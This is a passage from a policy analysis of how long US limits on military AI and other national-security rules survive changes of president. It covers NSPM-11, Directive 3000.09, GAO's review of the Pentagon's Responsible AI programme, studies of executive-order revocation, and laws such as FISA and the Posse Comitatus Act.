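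Like NSPM-11, the framework did not directly address Amodei's example of lawfully purchased records. Its closest provision banned tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency with any other reason to track them could argue that the ban did not apply. Biden had never expressly banned this kind of surveillance, so Trump did not remove such a ban.

The surveillance ban is in section 2(d) of NSPM-11, which also forbids using AI to "embed ideological bias" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal staff, 2026) describes these commitments as unusually clear but notes that no oversight body or reporting requirement backs them up. By contrast, an agency head who exempts a company from the memorandum's contractor rules must report the exemption to two White House advisers within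 30 days.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also objected to the wording. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that section 2(d) refers to the privacy of "American citizens", though many legal protections also cover noncitizens living in the United States. The wording does not take away anyone's rights, and the same section requires respect for the Constitution without limiting this to citizens. But a commander who reads it as a list of duties could easily conclude that noncitizens matter less.

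The administration justified the change mostly on grounds of speed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. It cited no project that any of the nine prohibitions had blocked, so some of them may have restricted little in practice.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging weapons, saw "more continuity than change" in the new memorandum because both presidents made human commanders accountable for AI. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum left open who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance, and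 wanted Congress to write the ban into law.

Parts of Biden's framework may return in a new policy. Trump ordered a policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026 and told its drafters to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, which his budget office issued in April 2025, still require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses. If the drafters copied them, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would keep a version of Biden's safety practices, though not necessarily his list of prohibited uses.

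### Drone strikes and landmines

There has been only one change of government since NSM-25, but two older sets of limits on military force show what can happen over several.

On 22 May 2013, Obama signed rules for drone strikes outside war zones, in places such as Yemen and Somalia. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not hurt civilians. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Obama described the policy in a speech the next day, but the government released the text only in August 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

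In October 2017 Trump replaced these rules with his own, which were also secret. He dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes without senior officials in Washington. Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, by requiring White House approval for strikes outside war zones. He did not announce the change, which the *New York Times* revealed in March. In October 2022 he signed permanent rules that required the president's approval before commanders could target a particular suspect. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Hegseth had relaxed the limits again, widening the range of people commanders could target and reducing the White House's role.

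Some rules survived the change of president, at least in part. Trump's 2017 rules kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the normal standard, but left more room for exceptions. In 2016, Obama had issued an executive order requiring an annual public count of civilians killed in strikes outside war zones. Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019, but a 2017 statute still obliged the Pentagon to report civilian deaths from its own operations. The statute did not cover the CIA's strikes, so the public count no longer included them.

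Landmine policy has a longer history. In May 1996 Bill Clinton ended American use of anti-personnel mines that stay active indefinitely, except in Korea. He declined to sign the 1997 treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, but in 1998 he set 2006 as a target for joining it. George W. Bush abandoned that aim in February 2004. He let the military use self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world and promised to end all use of long-lived mines after 2010. In September 2014 Obama banned the use of all anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Trump lifted this ban in January 2020, Biden restored it in June 2022, and the *Washington Post* reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had rescinded Biden's policy.

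Biden had already weakened the policy himself in November 2024, when he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine for its defense against Russia, although his 2022 rules restricted such transfers. As with Google's AI principles, the limit weakened because circumstances changed, without a change of government.

New presidents took from ten months to more than five years to change their predecessor's landmine policy, so the sixteen months in NSM-25's case is not long by comparison.

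### The assassination ban

The ban on assassination has lasted through eight changes of party in the White House. Ford's executive order of February 1976 banned government employees from engaging in "political assassination" or conspiring to do so. Carter replaced Ford's order in January 1978 but kept the ban. He removed the word "political" and extended the rule to anyone acting on the government's behalf. Reagan revoked Carter's order in December 1981 and copied the revised ban into Executive Order 12333, where it is section 2.11. George W. Bush rewrote much of Reagan's order in 2008 but did not change that section.

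The rule is therefore older than the order that contains it. Carter and Reagan could each easily have dropped it when they replaced the whole order, but both restated it. Its survival is thus better evidence of acceptance than the survival of a rule that nobody has looked at since its author left office. Carter and Reagan disagreed about much else in the order, including how far intelligence agencies could go in collecting information about Americans.

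The ban probably lasted because removing it would be embarrassing and keeping it has few drawbacks. A president who deleted the sentence would have to answer questions about whom the government now planned to kill. The ban also restricts less than it appears to, because none of the three orders defines "assassination", and lawyers have since interpreted the word to allow many deliberate killings. The Church Committee wanted a criminal statute against killing foreign leaders, but Congress never passed one. The prohibition still depends on an order that any president could amend, possibly in secret if the Office of Legal Counsel's view is correct.

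The AI rules differ from the ban in both respects. For example, few voters would notice if a president deleted a rule about inferring emotions from biometric data, and that rule is specific enough to constrain an agency.

### Thrower's study of revocations

These cases were all controversial, so they don't show what happens to an ordinary order. The main statistical study, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), examines executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013. It measures how long orders last before a president revokes them, using survival analysis, a method doctors use to study how long patients live after a treatment. The study includes orders still in force in 2013, counting them as having lasted at least until then.

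Thrower used a version called the Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the risk that a president will revoke an order at a given age, if it has survived until then. The model takes the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, each x is a characteristic of the order or the political situation, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. For example, if exp(b) is 0.7 for some characteristic, orders that have it face a risk 30 percent lower than otherwise similar orders of the same age.

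According to Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of unsigned study notes on the article, about a quarter of the orders had been revoked by 2013. The estimated risk of revocation was 30 percent lower for orders based on recent statutes, 24 percent lower for foreign policy orders than for domestic ones, and 20 percent lower for orders issued under divided government. Thrower's explanation for the last effect is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which a successor has less reason to cancel. The notes are inconsistent about the effect of a president's popularity, so their figures need some caution.

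A 30 percent lower risk of revocation matters, but it falls well short of making an order permanent. Suppose an order that rests only on the president's constitutional powers has a 2 percent chance of being revoked each year. About 67 percent of such orders would survive twenty years. If the risk were 30 percent lower, about 75 percent would survive.

The difference has a plausible legal explanation. If Congress has told the president to make rules on a subject, a successor who revokes them still has to carry out the statute, and may have to write similar rules. An order based only on the president's own powers creates no such duty. According to Knowt's notes, *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Thrower also expected strong legal authority to protect an order when a president with opposing views took office. This suggests that Congress could make a presidential order on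 AI limits more durable by requiring the president to issue one, even if it could not agree on the details. But Congress may also legislate more often on subjects where the parties already agree, in which case that agreement would explain part of the effect.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents had never revoked 74 percent of the nearly 6,500 non-ceremonial orders. The average order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under a president from the other party.

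In their online supplement, Lowande and Poznansky reported that Thrower's data attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president because the coding did not account for mid-year changes of president. Correcting the errors left her results broadly similar. The larger problem was that the estimates depended on which other factors the model included. The estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most reliable finding was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors with whom they disagree. The supplement does not similarly test the effect of statutory authority, so the 30 percent estimate rests on Thrower's original model.

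Many revocations also have little to do with politics. In 1986 Reagan signed a single order cancelling more than 360 others, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". Lowande and Poznansky found that most revoked orders were cancelled by a president of the same party as the one who issued them, and that 29 percent were cancelled by the president who had signed them.

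Counting revocations misses other kinds of change. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents altered half of all executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some overlap. A rule may also remain in force after the order that contained it is revoked. In these data, Ford's 1976 order counts as one that a later president replaced, although its best-known rule is still in force.

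The studies cover only executive orders. This is their most serious gap for military AI, because national security memoranda such as NSM-25 and the drone rules would not count. The data also do not include Trump's second term. *Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, 9 Bush orders that Obama revoked in his, and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked in 2017. In 2025 Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on a single day, most of them executive orders. If later presidents do the same, the historical survival rates will be too optimistic.

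### Why some orders outlive their authors

Many presidential orders survive simply because nobody objects to them. A president gains little from revoking an order on pay scales or a defunct commission, and these routine orders raise the average durability of orders overall.

Political resistance protects some other orders. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing Congress or high public disapproval, and that the effect is strongest for revocations. Organized groups can also defend an order that benefits them. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses theory to study how unilateral policies gain this support over time. Limits on military AI are at a disadvantage because most of the people they protect from surveillance don't know they are at risk, while the agencies and contractors that want fewer restrictions know what they stand to gain.

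Lowande and Poznansky emphasize that some orders last because their results are hard to reverse. Examples include orders to sell public land, declassify a document or move troops. Revoking the order later would not get the land back or make the document secret again. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, for example, but miles of barrier stayed up, and stopping the work meant cancelling contracts and changing the government's position in court.

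A rule against using something has to be enforced every day, and once a president revokes it, an agency can start doing what it prohibited. A limit is more durable if it removes the means of breaking it. The United States destroyed more than three million of its long-lived landmines during the 1990s, so there was much less to gain from lifting the ban on them by 2020, when Trump loosened landmine policy but kept that ban.

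The irreversible effects of NSPM-11 are more likely to favour using AI than restricting it. Trump ordered agencies to plan high-security computing centres, exchange data and models, and bring in the newest systems from several vendors. A later president could restore Biden's nine prohibitions with a signature, but by then the agencies would have the computers, the combined data and several years' experience of working without those rules.

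## Pentagon directives and the offices that apply them

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has lasted through three changes of president and party. Obama's Pentagon issued it in November 2012, and it remained in force under Trump, Biden and Trump again. It sets standards for designing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions and requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

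### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a commander sends a drone after a particular column of tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks the column and times the shot itself. If the commander tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the definitions a model of tank is not a specific group.

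Designs for both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

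The requirements for reliability are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for input. The military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators must have proper training, a display they can easily understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off.

A new autonomous weapon also needs two rounds of senior approval unless it is exempt. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before troops can use the weapon, the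 under secretary for acquisition replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials examine test results, training and a full legal review. If the developers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the mission or the kinds of target, the weapon may need both approvals again.

The exemptions mostly cover defensive systems that attack equipment (materiel, in military language) and not people.

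| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent to attack a particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone told to attack any tank of one model within an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| The same gun set to select and fire on people | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
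| Jammer that chooses which enemy radios to disrupt | Autonomous, but exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Landmine or cyber weapon | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Generally outside, because it is not a weapon system | No |

The service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about its category, and a working group of officials from across the department advises when asked. A programme office in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its drone as semi-autonomous.

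Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to publish it. Congress has since required the department to report waivers to congressional committees. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

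### From Obama to NSPM-11

The basic definition has barely changed since 2012. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, covered weapons that attack without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person.

Trump's Pentagon made only administrative edits to the directive, in May 2017. Biden's left it unchanged in 2021. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it on 25 January 2023, two years into Biden's term. Pentagon procedure expected officials to reissue or cancel a directive after about ten years, so that schedule probably influenced the timing more than the election did.

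The reissue added more procedure than restriction. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense (2023), and gained the working group and a full-page flowchart that helps officials decide whether a weapon needs review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The department's announcement, in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), also described the core as unchanged. The rewrite did loosen one rule by extending the 2012 exemption for local defence, which covered bases and vehicles with people in them, to supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels.

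The new version also included five ethical principles that Trump's first administration had adopted in February 2020. Under them, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021, four months after Biden took office, and they became more binding when the 2023 directive required weapons programmes to follow them.

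NSPM-11 ended this quiet period in June 2026. It ordered a yearly review, which is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 90-day deadline for the first update fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, three months after it should have been replaced. The department published both earlier versions, so a secret third one would depart from its practice.

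The likely content of the revision therefore has to be inferred. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, pointing to its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire. A Pentagon official answered more general concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text is less strict than that, since it sets out how to approve weapons that act without further human input. If the Pentagon does keep an operator in every decision, it does so by choice and could stop without changing the directive.

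Outside experts disagree about how much of the text needs to change. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software that finds, selects and attacks a target, instead of only the weapon at the end. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A broader definition could bring more systems under senior review, or it could give officials a reason to relax the review because it would cover so much.

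The yearly review may matter more than the first revision. Until now, an official who wanted to weaken the directive had to start a rewrite and justify it. From now on the directive comes up for revision every year, and people who want to keep a safeguard may have to argue for it each time. A president who wanted stricter rules could also use the yearly review.

### Why the directive lasted

Loose wording is part of the explanation. An official can defend many different arrangements as an appropriate level of human judgment, so a new administration had little reason to object to the phrase. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology, and he was not especially worried about the coming revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But the loose wording did not prevent Trump from ordering that revision.

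It also helped that the Pentagon wrote the rule for itself. The exemption for local defence fits weapons the armed forces already relied on, such as the Patriot missile batteries that protect bases and the Aegis system that protects ships. Authorship may also explain how the Pentagon treated two AI companies in early 2026, since it gave up little by deferring to its own directive. It blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on the company's own limit on autonomous weapons, then signed a contract with OpenAI that refers to Directive 3000.09.

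Lawyers, testers and weapons developers have found the directive useful. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that advocates thought the flowchart and working group helped developers find out what they had to do and whom to ask. An approval also protects a programme manager if the weapon later fails. Lawyers and testers benefit because the directive requires others to consult them. All these groups had good reasons to keep the directive, but they work for the defence secretary and could not stop a secretary from cancelling it.

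The timing best fits the explanation that the directive survived because it required the armed forces to give up little. During its first decade, they had few weapons close to use that selected targets on their own and fell outside the exemptions. That began to change in 2023 with Replicator, a Biden programme to field thousands of cheap drones. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the programme to speed up decisions on such weapons. At the time, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under review.

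By 2026 the military wanted such weapons in quantity. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive the same year. A single case cannot clearly show whether this demand led to the order, because the administration was also revising AI policy in general. Still, the directive survived while it got in the way of little, and the president ordered the rewrite when that changed. Its fourteen years in force are therefore weak evidence that a Pentagon directive can hold back a weapon that commanders want.

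### How offices outlast presidents

In his 1989 essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", Terry Moe argued that politicians who control an agency expect to lose control of it later, so they try to protect their policy through the agency's structure. They may write detailed procedures, hire professional staff who are hard to dismiss, or place the agency outside the president's direct control. Their opponents also bargain over the structure and often secure features that weaken the agency.

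David Lewis found that 62 percent of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period, and that a change of party in power made termination more likely. In later work he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. Agencies that Congress creates tend to be more insulated than those that presidents or their appointees create by order.

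By this measure, the offices that apply the Pentagon's AI rules are poorly protected. The directive created the working group on autonomous weapons, so a new directive can abolish it. The officials who conduct the senior review all serve under the defence secretary. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees the ethical principles, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations with Anthropic a few months later. The move may make coordination easier, but the office now has to raise its warnings through Michael, who has a strong interest in speed because his job includes getting new technology to the troops quickly.

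### Maven's growth under three administrations

Structure and routine also protect the programmes that limits are meant to restrain. Project Maven, the image-recognition programme that Google left after its employees protested, began in April 2017, three months into Trump's first term. Under Biden, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of it, and in late 2023 Maven became a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in budget plans. In May 2024 the Army awarded the software company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets. A year later, under Trump again, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The intelligence agency's director said at the time that Maven had more than 20,000 users.

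Neither change of president slowed this growth much. By 2025 Maven had a budget, a large contractor and thousands of trained users. If a president cancelled it, many officers would complain about losing a tool they were using, but most of them would not notice if the senior review of autonomous weapons were cancelled. This makes limits harder to preserve, even when both parties support them in principle.

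Directive 3000.09 also covers little of military AI. Maven, for example, recommends targets and a person decides whether to strike, so in most uses it is not an autonomous weapon and needs no approval under the directive. Yet an operator who receives hundreds of recommendations a day may have little time to question any of them. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Early in that war, American forces also mistakenly hit a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. It is not clear whether AI helped select the school. But a rule that only requires a human to choose the target would not prevent this kind of error, since the human may be relying on the same bad data.

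### What happens when the staff leave

A rule that requires testing or legal review depends on the people who do that work. Since early 2025, Hegseth has cut or replaced three groups of them.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, evaluates whether weapons have met them, and approves test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The armed services also test weapons themselves, but they want to buy those weapons, which is why Congress set up an independent office.

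*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. It also describes a Senate committee's bill that would write much of the directive into law and rely on the same office to check that autonomous weapons work as intended. If Congress passed the bill and accepted the budget request, the office would have fewer people to carry out more legal duties.

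The second group worked on preventing harm to civilians. In 2022 Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan to place specialists in military commands and create a centre to study past mistakes. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close it, along with the policy office that ran the programme. The law made it harder for Hegseth to abolish the centre formally, but did not require him to keep its experts. Losing them matters for autonomous weapons because someone has to judge whether a design properly accounts for people who are not targets. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to this work.

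The third group is senior military lawyers. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as "roadblocks". The directive still requires legal review at both stages, and the new lawyers may apply the law of war as carefully as their predecessors did. But they know why Hegseth removed their predecessors, and may be slower to object to a weapon he wants. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because the file would still contain a completed review.

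These cases qualify the theory of agency structure, under which offices created by statute should be more durable than those set up by order. Congress had created the test office and the civilian-harm centre by statute, so Hegseth could not simply abolish them. But a defence secretary can still weaken an office considerably if the statute that establishes it sets no minimum staff or budget.

### The Government Accountability Office study

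In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for applying its 2020 ethical principles. Hicks set out six tenets for the programme in 2021, including oversight, testing and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them). It asked each about one AI project, such as a system that recognises targets automatically. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that no one could tell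 from ten cases how widespread any problem was.

Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and all ten had taken at least one governance step for the project in question. But four officials reported that their project had no requirements aligned with the tenets. Seven officials expected someone to monitor their system continuously once it was in use, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps.

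Officials described their own projects, so the survey may make compliance look better than it is. GAO also has no comparable survey from before Trump returned to office, so nobody can say whether compliance fell after the change of government or had always been patchy.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024, around the end of Biden's presidency, until August 2025, under Trump. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risks, so they had not abandoned the subject. But officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter saying how often it must meet, and GAO warned that its meetings could lapse again.

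A 2023 memo authorised ten positions in the division that runs the programme, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials thought further hiring unlikely during the reorganisation. Trump's administration may have inherited part of the shortage, since it is not clear how many positions Biden's Pentagon had filled. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

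GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, so they indicate what officials should do but are not binding. Officials probably risk little by ignoring them.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy kept the name Responsible AI but changed the programme's purpose. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Under the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which the directive still lists word for word, its own staff were to exercise care and be able to shut down a system that misbehaved. Under the new strategy, an official could cite Responsible AI as a reason to reject a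 company's safety restrictions.

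## Permanent laws

Repealing a law with no expiry date usually takes more than the president and a majority in both chambers, because ending debate in the Senate generally requires 60 of the 100 votes. Since January 1979, one party has held the White House, the House and 60 Senate seats for only a few months, in 2009 and early 2010. The rest of the time, a party that wanted to remove a limit has generally needed votes from the other party. Without them, the limit stays, even if the president and most members of Congress dislike it.

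A law's gaps also remain if Congress does nothing. If Congress leaves a key term undefined or gives the president a broad exception, reformers need as many votes to fix it as opponents would need to repeal the law.

### Interrogation

The law on interrogation is the clearest test of whether turning an order into a statute protects it, because the next president openly favoured what the law prohibited. In 2005 Congress restricted Pentagon interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, but left out the CIA, which had waterboarded prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Congress voted to extend the rule to the CIA in 2008, but George W. Bush vetoed the bill. The House voted 225–188 to override him, well short of the required two-thirds.

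On 22 January 2009, two days after his inauguration, Obama signed Executive Order 13491, which limited all interrogators, including the CIA's, to the Army field manual and closed the agency's secret prisons. A successor could have cancelled the order just as quickly.

Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein set out to prevent that. McCain, a Republican, had survived torture as a prisoner of war in Vietnam. Feinstein, a Democrat, had led the Senate's investigation of the CIA programme. On 16 June 2015 the Senate voted 78–21 to add their amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. All 21 opponents were Republicans, but 32 Republicans voted in favour. Obama vetoed the first version of the act over an unrelated budget dispute, then signed a second on 25 November with the amendment intact.

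The amendment limits interrogators to techniques listed in the field manual when they question anyone the United States holds in an armed conflict. The FBI and other law enforcement agencies are exempt. The Pentagon must review the manual every three years, keep it public and publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

During the 2016 campaign Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". Five days after his inauguration, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and begun a study of whether to reopen the CIA's prisons. McCain replied that the president could sign whatever orders he liked, but "the law is the law". Trump said he still thought torture worked but would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it. Trump never signed the draft, and even Obama's order remained in force through Trump's first term.

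The statute is probably only part of the reason the limit survived. Mattis and many other officers opposed harsher methods, and the CIA had little wish to repeat a programme that had led to years of investigations. The agency also no longer ran prisons, so nobody had much occasion to break the rule. But if Obama's order had been the only obstacle, Trump could have revoked it on his first day. Changing the statute would have required the approval of a Senate in which 78 members had voted for the limit nineteen months earlier.

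One weakness of the law is that the Pentagon writes the manual. Congress defined it as the 2006 edition "or any similar successor", so a defence secretary could change which techniques are legal without a vote in Congress. An appendix to the existing manual already allows interrogators to isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours of sleep a night. Congress reduced this risk by requiring the Pentagon to publish revisions in advance and forbidding any that involve force or the threat of it. A separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment applies whatever the manual contains.

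### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

A 1968 law required warrants for wiretaps in criminal cases but expressly left alone whatever power the president had to order wiretaps for national security. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) repealed that exception and made its own procedures and those of the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. An official who deliberately bypasses those procedures can face up to five years in prison.

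To tap a phone under FISA, the government must show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a tap before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days (originally 24 hours). The government may also tap phones without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, and for up to a year on lines that only foreign powers use.

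The word "exclusive" matters because of the steel seizure case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Without the clause, a president could argue that FISA was only one of several ways to obtain a wiretap. George W. Bush authorized wiretaps outside FISA after 2001 despite the clause, and Congress restated it more firmly in 2008.

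FISA has remained law through eight changes of president, seven of which also changed the party in the White House. But its definition of "electronic surveillance" is dated and mostly covers intercepting communications or using a device to monitor people. An agency that buys phone locations from a data broker intercepts nothing, and FISA does not regulate how analysts use records bought that way, so Amodei's example of mass surveillance falls outside the act. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 to bar agencies from buying many such records without a court order, but the Senate never voted on the bill, and congressional inaction has left this gap in place along with the rest of FISA.

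### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, passed in 1878, a century before FISA. The Army had helped protect Black voters in the South after the Civil War, and Democrats, who had won the House in 1874, wanted federal troops out of Southern politics. They attached the ban to an Army funding bill. It bars soldiers from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. Violations carry up to two years in prison, though nobody is known to have been convicted. The ban covered only the Army until Congress added the Air Force in 1956 and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021.

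The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, parts of which date from 1807. It allows the president to use troops against a rebellion, or when he "considers" that unlawful obstructions make it impracticable to enforce federal law in the ordinary way. Congress defined almost none of these terms and left the judgment largely to the president. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not apply to National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

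In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard members and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. He took control of the Guard under a statute that applies when a president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the law, and did not invoke the Insurrection Act.

Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on 2 September, after a three-day trial, that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds. Their training materials listed law enforcement tasks that the act forbids, but their superiors had told them that a constitutional exception allowed four of them, including crowd control. Breyer held that no such exception existed. The act was still in force, but the officials directing the troops had interpreted it more narrowly. An appeals court suspended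 his injunction two days later, so his ruling had little immediate effect.

In a related case, *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 on 23 December 2025 to leave in place an order blocking a Guard deployment to Chicago. In an unsigned opinion, the Court interpreted "regular forces" to mean the professional military. On that reading, the president can probably call up the Guard under this statute only where he could lawfully use the military to execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. The ruling was preliminary, but eight days later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

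A law from 1878 therefore helped restrain Trump when he wanted to do what it forbids. But restraining him took more than six months and relied mainly on another statute, and he could still invoke the Insurrection Act.

The act would be less useful against military AI, because courts have distinguished active policing from passive help. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a case from the siege of Wounded Knee, a federal judge treated advice, loans of equipment and reconnaissance flights as passive help that the act allows. By the same reasoning, military analysts could probably use an AI model to analyze aerial images for the police, as long as they left any arrests to the police. A 1981 law also lets the military give the police information it collects during normal operations.

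### What Congress has enacted on military AI

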